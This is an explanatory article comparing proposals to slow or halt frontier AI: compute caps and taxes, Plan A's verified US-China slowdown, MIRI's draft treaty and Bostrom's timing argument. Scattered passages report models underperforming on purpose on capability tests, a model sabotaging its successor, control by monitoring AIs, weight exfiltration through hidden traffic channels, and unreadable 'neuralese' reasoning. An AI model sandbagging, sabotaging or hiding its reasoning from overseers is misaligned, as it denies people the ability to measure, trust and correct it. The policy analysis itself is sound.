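Suppose a company would buy 60 units of compute for research without a tax, and a 50% tax cuts this to 40. If better AI then doubles the value of research, the company buys 80 units, more than it did before the tax. A cap of 40 units would still limit the company to 40.

Calero sees some benefit in this weakening, because it releases part of the overhang that builds up behind a fixed limit. Taxes also let the most valuable research continue, and the government can spend the revenue on preparing for AI. But the companies willing to pay most may be the most dangerous ones, particularly if AI has started to speed up its own development. Someone who mainly fears an intelligence explosion should therefore prefer the cap to the tax.

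Governments sometimes combine the two by letting companies trade permits under a total cap, as they do for carbon emissions. Calero thinks this suits AI less well. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it, but a computing operation at a frontier AI company may be much more dangerous than one at a start-up.

### One company's budget under both designs

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $40 billion a year. In 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. A company that spent $40 billion a year on compute and divided it the same way would spend about 60%, or $24 billion, on research and $16 billion on serving customers.

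Calero gives no figures for the cap or the tax, so the figures here are invented. The cap is $12 billion of research compute a year. The company pays no tax on the first $4 billion, 25% on the next $4 billion and 100% on the last $4 billion.

| Yearly compute | Today | Minimum shares | Cap and tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $16 billion | at least $28 billion | at least $28 billion |
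| Published safety research | none required | at least $10 billion | none required |
| All other research and training | $24 billion | at most $2 billion | at most $12 billion |
| Tax on research | none | none | up to $5 billion |

Under either design, customers get at least $28 billion of compute if the company uses all of its compute. The minimum shares cut other research to a twelfth of today's level, while the cap cuts it by half. The tax might cut it further, because the last $4 billion of research compute would cost the company $8 billion. If that compute isn't worth the price, the company would stop at $8 billion of research and pay $1 billion in tax. A lower cap could make Calero's design as strict as the minimum shares.

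The example also shows why the limit on single training runs matters. If a tenth of research compute goes into the final run, the company now spends $2.4 billion on it. Under the yearly cap alone, it could put all $12 billion into one run, five times as much as today. Its research would suffer, but its next model could still be far more capable.

A limit set as a minimum share loosens as a company grows. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year. If the company in the example could keep that up for two years, 5% of its compute would cost $32 billion, more than it spends on all research today. Such growth would be hard to sustain, but even slower growth would weaken this kind of limit, though not a fixed cap. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares as needed. Companies might respond by making their models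 underperform on tests of AI research. The group thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the models further on such tasks and checking whether hidden abilities appear.

Fixed caps create a different problem by shrinking the leader's advantage. Suppose a competitor is a quarter of the leader's size and spends $6 billion on research. Under the minimum shares, both companies can use 5% of their compute for capability research, and the leader keeps its four-to-one advantage. Under the cap, the leader drops to $12 billion while the competitor can keep its $6 billion and pay half a billion in tax, so the advantage falls to two to one. Calero acknowledges that company caps bind only the leaders and let more followers catch up, which makes some risks worse. A leader could also split into several companies, each with its own cap, unless the law counted them together.

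Both designs move compute from research to customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to suggest that compute for safety research might instead come from customers. In the model, a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. If going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. But if finishing frontier development sooner would do little for customers, taking compute from capability research as well is the better policy in the model.

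Gan's result depends partly on the limit on delay, which restricts how much extra time slower research can provide. Someone who thinks alignment needs many extra years would set a much looser limit and might get a different answer. The model is still a useful warning that slowing capability research is only one possible sacrifice for safety, and that giving customers more compute has a downside too.

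### A limit on risk instead of compute

The AI Futures Project admits that limiting research to a constant share of compute would add most of the extra time at fairly low capability levels. Suppose an early stage of progress would take 12 months at full speed, and a later, much more dangerous stage would take 2. A rule that halves the speed of both adds 12 months to the early stage but only 2 to the later one. Extra time is worth more in the later stage, partly because researchers then have more capable AI to help them. To address this, Calero would tighten or loosen the limits as evidence comes in.

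Under the risk limit that the AI Futures Project considers ideal, the government would appoint several outside assessors to estimate how much risk a company will create over a coming period. The company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a limit. It could do that by slowing down, withdrawing a model that had tried to sabotage its successor, or switching to a safer algorithm that needed 10 times the compute. Under a compute cap, companies would get no credit for the last two.

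If each of three companies creates the 1% monthly risk of AI takeover in the group's example, and each month's risk is independent of the others,

total risk after *m* months = 1 − 0.99^(3*m*)

The total risk reaches 40% after 17 months and 42% after 18. The AI Futures Project was aiming for around 40% over 18 months, the time it supposed AI would need at full speed to get from Automated Coder to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. The arithmetic is about right, but the 18-month figure is questionable because the companies would no longer be going at full speed. If the same progress took 30 months, a 1% monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the limit would have to be just under 0.6% a month.

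Risk limits also give the government more room for abuse. An official could pressure assessors to punish a company the government disliked, and the company would struggle to prove that the assessors were biased. A minimum share of compute applies equally to everyone, and anyone with the records can see whether a company complied. Monthly risk limits also give companies little reason to fund safety research that would take years to produce results. For these reasons the AI Futures Project would start with compute and move to risk later.

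Even the simpler rules may need a new law. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require pacing now with very little preparation, but some commenters on its post disagreed. One pointed out that no federal statute mentions how companies divide their compute, and estimated that a new one would take four to six years to come into force. On that schedule, enforcement could begin after the Automated Coder milestone. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. A third worried that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, which is voluntary, once an audit threatened to restrict training. AI auditors would need a legal right to enter, as bank examiners have.

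## The case for an internationally verified slowdown

A country can slow down its own AI companies only until its rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project published a plan to get around this problem in July 2026, a month before it proposed rationing research compute in the United States. Under the plan, the United States and China would slow down together, and each would be able to check that the other was complying. *AI 2040*, the post that announced the plan, says superintelligence would then arrive in 2040 instead of 2030.

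The group calls this Plan A. It is a year-by-year story with more than a dozen technical supplements, and the authors offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the US government makes good decisions throughout, while other governments do what the authors think they really would. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complained that this makes it hard to tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism.

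Plan A proposes a relative slowdown followed by a pause, so Axios' *First look* (2026) was only partly right to sum up the group's advice as "slow everything down". Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, told a critic that the plan is to advance quickly to AI as capable as the best human experts, and only then to pause. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo says that before the pause, AI would keep improving at about the pace of the past couple of decades. He expects progress would otherwise accelerate once AI does the research.

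### From counting chips to superintelligence

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 US election. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029, and by 2030 the inspectors and monitoring equipment are in place.

The two governments begin with the chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how they would find them. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The governments can order these companies to sell only to licensed buyers, and send inspectors to check. Chips already in use are harder to find, but most are in data centres that need a power plant's worth of electricity, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

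The governments would then move these chips to licensed sites, where each side could inspect the other's. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment to add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. Each government, rather than a world regulator, would regulate its own companies. Other countries would join in return for a share of the benefits.

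Alexander thinks China might agree because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Some readers doubt this. One commentator whom Mowshowitz cites thinks China would accept equality with the United States, but not a deal that kept it permanently behind. Another reader objected to treating China as a single actor. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people much richer could still reduce the power of the country's leaders, who would have to sign it.

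Once the monitoring works, companies train more capable models under a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Altman's rising ceiling is similar, but here two rival governments would have to agree on every increase.

In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at roughly the level of the best human experts. The authors think people could still control AI systems at that level, even ones that didn't share human goals, by keeping them in guarded data centres and having AIs from other companies watch them. The systems would also be capable enough to transform the economy, and enormous numbers of them could work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade on their own, but finds it plausible that they could do it in a few years with the help of a billion trustworthy expert-level AIs, each thinking 100 times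 as fast as a person. If they couldn't, the pause would continue.

Plan A depends on expert-level AIs being trustworthy, because misaligned AIs could produce research that only looked good. It would therefore use the early part of the pause to make these AIs honest enough to rely on. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects people and AIs working together this way to settle on wrong answers, though he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen.

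Around 2040, if everyone is very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. People still make ordinary policy. The AIs then start building superintelligence. Alexander says this happens so soon mainly to keep the story moving, and that people should let the AIs wait until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe.

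### Why the gains would come from chips

As the ceiling rises, companies can reach each new level with more training compute, better software or both. Under Plan A, governments would steer companies towards compute, so that most of the improvement comes from larger training runs. Algorithmic progress would slow while the number of chips kept growing, which is roughly the opposite of what people might expect from a slowdown.

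The authors prefer compute because governments can count chips and, if necessary, destroy them, whereas nobody can take back an idea once it has spread. If the agreement collapsed, the United States and China would destroy the chips made since it began. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. They could also build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. China could then destroy the American chips without attacking the United States, and vice versa. The authors hope this would avoid a war and discourage either side from leaving the deal.

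An invented example shows why the source of progress matters. Suppose that effective compute grows 1,000-fold before the agreement fails.

| | Mostly compute | Mostly software |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| Growth in software efficiency | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Growth in effective compute | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| What remains after destroying the new chips | 10-fold | 100-fold |
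| Software gain available to a secret project | about 5-fold | about 22-fold |

AI is equally capable in both cases while the agreement lasts. If it fails, countries that relied on software keep ten times as much of the gain and can race from a more dangerous starting point. The last row uses the authors' rough guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects, and assumes this means 67% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. A secret project would have few chips, so it would benefit greatly from better software.

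Kokotajlo also thinks that making a familiar type of AI larger, or running more copies of it, adds only a little risk, while the methods people used to control it might fail on a new design. Extra compute can also make it more practical to choose a safer design. If the safest design needed 10 times as much compute as the alternative, a company with a fixed stock of chips would slow down tenfold by choosing it, but a company whose stock was growing quickly could make up the difference in a year or two.

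Compute and ideas aren't always easy to separate. A new model architecture may fit in a short paper, while a huge library of training tasks, or software designed around a particular chip, is much harder to copy. The authors would steer companies towards improvements that don't spread easily. They don't expect to completely stop those that do, partly because alignment research probably can't succeed without also improving algorithms.

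Both halves of this policy have critics. Tom Davidson worries that the growing stock of chips would make a breakdown more dangerous, and one reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

### Publishing nearly everything

Plan A would slow algorithmic progress in two ways. Governments could ban methods they considered dangerous, and companies would have to publish almost all their research, so they would gain less from finding a better method. Plan A calls the second policy total research transparency. It also supports the bans, because a country can object to a rival's method only if it knows about it.

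The group's *AI 2040 transparency plan* separates data centres that serve customers from those that do research. The customer data centres would run only approved models, and most customers could keep their conversations private. All training and experiments would take place in the research centres, where outsiders could see the code, the experiments and the AIs' written reasoning. Members of the public could buy compute there and run tests on a half-trained model. Model weights and some of the training data and settings would stay secret.

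The research centres could send out only about 1 megabyte of data per second, to keep model weights from leaking, and a public database would store a copy of everything they sent. At that speed, stealing 10 terabytes of weights would take 116 days even if the thief used the whole connection, and someone would probably notice. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of the traffic would need about 32 years. But a description of a new algorithm could get out in less than a second. One reader wanted firmer numbers for how much information people could hide in such traffic, since the authors admit that a cheat might use these channels for secret research.

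The authors compared this with two more secretive arrangements, and guessed how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Arrangement | What people outside learn | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | What researchers remember and what inspectors' edited reports reveal | about 47% |
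| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and inspectors can't leave or communicate | about 14% |

The authors call these estimates very rough and say they aren't security experts. If the estimates are about right, publishing everything leaks only 20 percentage points more than filtered transparency, because researchers who go home take their ideas with them. Preventing most leaks would require confining the researchers.

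Publication could slow algorithmic progress by discouraging research, but this is a secondary reason for the authors to want it. They worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and they think governments will regulate badly if the only experts with up-to-date information work for the companies. Publication would also make it harder for a company or a government to train AI with a hidden loyalty to itself.

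Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by an employee of METR, describes how little outside experts can learn today. For a report on the risk that AI companies lose control of their models, METR had to show that every question was connected to that risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could also remove whatever they liked before METR shared the answers, so for months only a few METR staff could discuss the evidence. Once they could talk to other experts, they heard many considerations they had missed.

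The METR employee nevertheless expects governments to settle for outside auditors, since full publication would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the US lead over China. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors also thought that more ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo disagrees, citing role-playing exercises in which participants act as governments, companies and AIs. In one, governments restricted compute without finding out what companies used it for. Alignment research made little progress over several years, a new US administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice in the ten or so games that began with a Plan A agreement. These games are weak evidence about what real governments would do, because the players decide what happens, but they do show how a slowdown could gain time without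 producing much progress on alignment.

### Would companies stop looking for better algorithms?

The transparency plan illustrates the effect on incentives with "neuralese", which is reasoning in strings of numbers. Today's leading models do much of their reasoning in ordinary text, which people can check for signs of deception. A model that reasoned in neuralese might be more efficient, but people couldn't read its reasoning. Many researchers would regret this, yet each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a competitor develops it first.

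If companies had to publish everything, a company could see that its competitors weren't working on neuralese, and it would gain little by developing the method because its competitors would get it immediately. If audits were confidential, a company that developed neuralese could keep the advantage. It might even try to persuade the government that neuralese was safer than it sounded.

In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that openness has driven most of AI's progress, citing the Transformer, which Google published and OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on. The critic would punish researchers for sharing new methods and welcome a rule that kept OpenAI's discoveries inside OpenAI.

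The history shows that published methods spread quickly, which the authors don't dispute. It is weaker evidence about incentives, because a company that published one discovery could still keep its later improvements secret and profit from them. Nobody has tried making every leading company publish almost everything. Publication would help researchers build on each other's work but give companies less reason to fund research. The available evidence doesn't show which effect would be larger.

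One of the authors replied that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was and whether companies' safety arguments were sound. He was open to a stricter policy if there were enough political support and a way to limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that if only American and Chinese officials knew about an extremely efficient algorithm, either government could secretly use it.

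A different critic thought the transparency plan neglected the advantage of being first. The company that invents a method already understands it and can use it while competitors are still testing it. The shared ceiling would take away part of this advantage, since no company could use the method to build a model above the limit. But the inventor could still reach the ceiling sooner or more cheaply. The plan's claim that publication "removes the incentive" to race for better algorithms is therefore too strong, since publication would only weaken that incentive.

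Companies might also switch to research that others can't easily use, such as research that depends on their own data or hardware. The authors would welcome this, since they want software progress to take forms that don't spread. When a reader suggested that companies would invest less in algorithms if they had to share them, the authors called this "a feature, not a bug".

The proposal is weaker against the danger from models whose weights are already public. Anyone who has downloaded such a model could try to improve it with a newly published method, and no government could take the method back. Its main protection against leaks is to prevent dangerous algorithms from being developed at all. However, the system that lets a government see a rival's research also shows that research to everyone else, so a ban works only if officials recognise the danger in early experiments, before anyone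 has a method worth copying.

The authors also acknowledge that a company required to publish every result might avoid tests that could make its models look bad. They expect the leading companies and much of the US government to oppose full publication, though Boaz Barak of OpenAI praised the plan's push for transparency and wider access.

### Why the authors also fear going too slowly

If slowing down makes AI safer, waiting 50 years might seem better than waiting 10. Alexander's main objection is that the agreement probably wouldn't last that long. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, ran into trouble over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. If an agreement has the same chance *p* of collapsing each year,

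chance that it lasts *n* years = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an agreement had an illustrative 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting 10 years, a 36% chance of lasting 20 and an 8% chance of lasting 50. A plan that needs the agreement to last a decade would therefore be much more likely to succeed than one that needs it to last half a century.

The agreement also becomes harder to enforce as chips and algorithms improve. A dangerous model that needs a giant data centre today might one day need only a university's computers, and inspectors could then no longer hope to find every site. Governments could delay this by restricting research and computing much more widely, but Alexander fears such controls would be authoritarian or hold back the whole economy. The authors calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need somewhat more than a decade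 to become a serious threat.

Waiting is risky even if the agreement holds, because nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible and advanced AI might help prevent them. As alignment research makes AI safer, each further year of delay helps less, while these risks add up. Alexander thinks this tradeoff alone would justify a delay of decades but not centuries.

### The alternatives and the odds

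The authors compare Plan A with four other courses that a US president might choose in 2029:

- **Plan B:** slow down somewhat, and sabotage Chinese AI so that the United States stays ahead.
- **Plan C:** use up the US lead on safety measures, which gains a few months at most.
- **Plan D:** let companies race to superintelligence as fast as they can.
- **Plan S:** shut down the development of new AI, while existing models stay in use.

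Domestic speed limits without a deal with China come closest to Plan C. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because he expects a shutdown to break down eventually, having achieved little in the time it gained. He isn't certain, and the group says Plan S might be better.

The people who spent a year designing Plan A put the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together these estimates give about a 4 to 17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids disaster. Kokotajlo accepts this risk because he thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the current race continues.

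Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, thinks that inspections and very strong transparency would achieve a good deal even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly. Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order of steps, and now thinks the United States should limit its own companies first and then invite China to match those limits.

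## The case for stopping instead of slowing

Some people think any speed limit is too much of a compromise, because AI would still approach a level of capability that nobody knows how to control. They want governments to halt frontier progress until researchers can show that continuing is safe, which might take decades.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked out the case for stopping in the most detail. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's governance team recommends building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide, and later using it for a coordinated halt. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the same team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

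### Why they don't trust any rate

To set a safe speed, a regulator has to know roughly how far AI is from becoming dangerous, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows this. Before training a model, developers can't confidently predict what it will be able to do. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how companies train new ones, which takes much more intrusive monitoring.

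Suppose AI becomes uncontrollable at some threshold within the next 40 points of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with every point equally likely. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, AI has a 35% chance of crossing the threshold in the first year. Halving the rate cuts that chance to about 18%, but AI still crosses the threshold within six years instead of three. The slower rate helps only if people use the extra time to find out where the threshold is, or to make models beyond it safe. Supporters of a halt would do that work before advancing AI any further.

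Scher and colleagues also accept less risk than the AI Futures Project, whose example of a risk limit would still leave about a 40% chance of an AI takeover. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and point out that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely.

A halt doesn't remove all the uncertainty, because somebody has to decide where to stop. The MIRI team proposes setting the limit slightly below the training size of models that were near the frontier in August 2025.

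### The draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the treaty as the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that ran it day to day. The treaty measures training in FLOP (floating-point operations), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
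| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars |
| Further training of older models, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and training it would have been illegal under the proposed rules. People could keep using existing models but could not make major changes to them. The rules restrict changes because companies have released the weights of many large models, and no government can recall those weights.

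Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. At half their maximum speed, 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. They could also require slow connections between chips, which still allow people to run a model but make it hard to train one.

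The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. A country that left would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

The draft concentrates on training because its authors could assume in 2025 that running existing models did little to advance AI research. They warned that AI able to automate much of its own development would require controls on running models too. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so a treaty would probably need those extra controls, which the draft doesn't work out.

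### What research the treaty would ban

Limits on training size become less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 16 H100s today would need only one in about two and a half years, and governments would have to monitor single chips to keep the same control. At Ho's guess of a tenfold improvement each year, the same drop would take about 14 months. Progress can also jump. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

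The treaty would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities, for example across many small sites
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Researchers could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, as long as the work didn't advance general capabilities.

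A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member country, would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Countries would have to prevent anyone from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. The division could move the boundaries as the field changed, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

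Each country would punish violations through its own agency. The United States and China could check on each other by interviewing researchers, tracking where former AI researchers worked, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments might be able to track many of them. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would be limited to approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign that someone had done banned research. Whistleblowers could claim asylum in other member countries.

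The MIRI team admits that a few researchers working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers could escape the controls in its draft treaty. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the whole Executive Council agreed to the inspection, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The other side would then have to rely on its spies. If they found credible evidence of a secret project, the treaty would allow sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

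These powers over chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think the present course is worse because it might leave ten or fewer people in control of a superintelligence.

### A fixed cap and a prohibition

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a hard cap on the compute used to train a model, to limit how capable AI becomes, and another on the compute used to operate it, to limit how fast it works. Governments would write the caps into law and have chipmakers build them into AI chips, much as phone makers build in security features.

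Aguirre wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would encourage companies to build powerful "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three, and would make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm. He thinks many of the risks would remain even if researchers solved alignment, because a few companies could still use obedient AI to take over most economic activity. An alignment breakthrough alone therefore wouldn't justify lifting the caps, in his view.

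A fixed cap on training compute slows AI progress without stopping it, because methods keep improving. To stop progress, governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research as MIRI proposes.

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

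The statement contains no compute limit and does not specify how far short of superintelligence companies would have to stop. Even a supporter of Plan A could sign it, because that plan would hold AI at the level of human experts for years. The MIRI draft does set training limits, and governments would assume that anyone who broke them without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence.

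### Fewer chips or fewer shared ideas

Plan A would let the number of chips grow and hold back algorithms. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant proposed the reverse, called "Plan A*". Governments would severely restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, though slowly, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. The participant thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own.

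In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson similarly suggests banning new AI chips and chip factories, then raising capability gradually through software. If this went badly, governments could still add chips, whereas a government that started with a huge stock of chips would find it very hard to destroy them. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and companies might turn to efficient models whose reasoning people can't read. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with software.

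Others would remove the chips altogether. The AI researcher David Krueger, in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, presents this as a way to avoid choosing between government spying on everyone and leaving terrorists free to use AI to make biological weapons. A reader of Plan A described a version in which the United States, its allies and China would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and would break up the teams that know how to build them. The reader estimated that rebuilding these and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, giving governments time to revive a failed agreement.

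The same reader doubted that officials could control algorithms nearly as well, and imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Its model seems subtly smarter, but the standard tests don't show why. By the time American regulators raise the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Months later, signs emerge that the method makes models more deceptive, and the president has to persuade several other leaders to give it up.

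One of Plan A's authors replied that dismantling the chip supply might be as good as Plan A or better. But he worried that a country could hide 100,000 chips for a secret project, which would give it a far greater advantage if nobody else had any. The reader thought spies would probably find such a project, and that most of its chips would fail after about five years anyway. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying chips, but preferred to monitor them so that people could keep using existing AI.

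One critic of Plan A would punish researchers for sharing new methods. The critic feared that someone would discover an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and that controls on data centres would then no longer help. Under the critic's proposal, only researchers with a security clearance could learn about advanced methods, much as the United States restricts nuclear secrets, and the United States and China would each place officials in the other's laboratories. Ideally, the critic would also have governments ban founding or funding AI companies and training new researchers.

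The MIRI draft, which would ban publishing and teaching, is close to this. The critic accepts secrecy, even though it would leave the public less informed, because they believe the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control is 98% if the leading companies keep advancing as they have. Someone who put the chance at 10% might reasonably decide that keeping the public informed matters more.

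### Whether a halt would use its time well

Kokotajlo worries that a halt would achieve little before it broke down. Suppose, for example, that two agreements each collapse after three years. Under the first, AI stays as it is, and researchers do three years' worth of alignment work. Under the second, AI improves slowly and doubles the pace of that work each year, so they do 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 years' worth.

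This comparison assumes that better AI would help with the hardest parts of alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt this because the first AI systems as capable as people may not solve the problem quickly, and more capable systems may be too dangerous to rely on. The MIRI team calls depending on them an "irresponsible gamble". If AI doesn't speed up the hardest parts, the second agreement also yields only three years of progress, and the race restarts with more dangerous models.

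A halt may also be harder to sustain, because countries give up more of AI's benefits each year and don't gain better AI to help them verify the deal. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* argued that no agreement against all AI progress could last for millennia, and that when one failed the world would face the same choice again, perhaps with a stronger China.

Supporters of a halt reply that a simple rule against training larger models requires far less judgment than Plan A's repeated decisions about raising the ceiling. Some also expect the world to improve during a halt. The reader who wanted to destroy the chip factories hoped that by 2126 the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. But Europe has gone through a world war since 1926, so the comparison also suggests that a long wait is risky.

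Another participant would use the time to make people more intelligent, for example through genetic technology, so that they could handle alignment better. A Plan A author replied that smarter people might just race faster, and that raising intelligence substantially across the whole population would take at least 40 years.

Governments wouldn't have to choose between stopping and slowing before they began. Either course requires them to find the chips and agree on inspections, and Plan A starts by stopping large-scale AI research for about six months. They would have to make the choice once somebody proposed restarting that research.

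## The case against speed limits

Opponents of speed limits have little in common. In *Roundup #88*, a September post on the blog Noahpinion, Smith (2026) counted five main groups: the Trump administration, which worries about economic growth; investors; libertarians and techno-optimists; people who fear that China would take the lead; and progressives who had spent years insisting that AI doesn't work. Their arguments sometimes conflict. Delay can cause millions of deaths only if AI is about to become extremely powerful, which some of these groups deny.

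### The cost of waiting

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the argument briefly in a manifesto: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* repeated the line in July 2026.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument with numbers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

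Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Building it immediately then gives people more expected years than never building it if

(1 − chance that AI kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. But few supporters of limits want to give up superintelligence forever, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. In the basic model,

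best delay = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces that risk, *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Research cuts risk by 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
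|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom accepts some delays. In a more detailed version of his argument, safety research moves fastest just after developers have a system capable of general human-level work, because they can then study the system itself. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before using it widely. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A minimum age for models used in AI research fits this advice better than a constant cap on research compute, because more of the age limit's effect comes late.

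The basic model also overstates deaths during a short wait. Its death rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people. The real figure is 62 million, or 170,000 a day. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, using the real rate in the formula raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years.

Supporters of limits can also answer with a simpler calculation. If AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, an assumption that favors their opponents, a year's delay would result in 62 million deaths, just under 0.8% of everyone alive. The delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. A 90-day delay would need to lower the chance by about 0.2 points, and Plan A's ten years by about 7.6. For short delays, this is a strong reply if the risk is anywhere near 10% and people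 use the time well, but it fails if the extra time doesn't make AI any safer.

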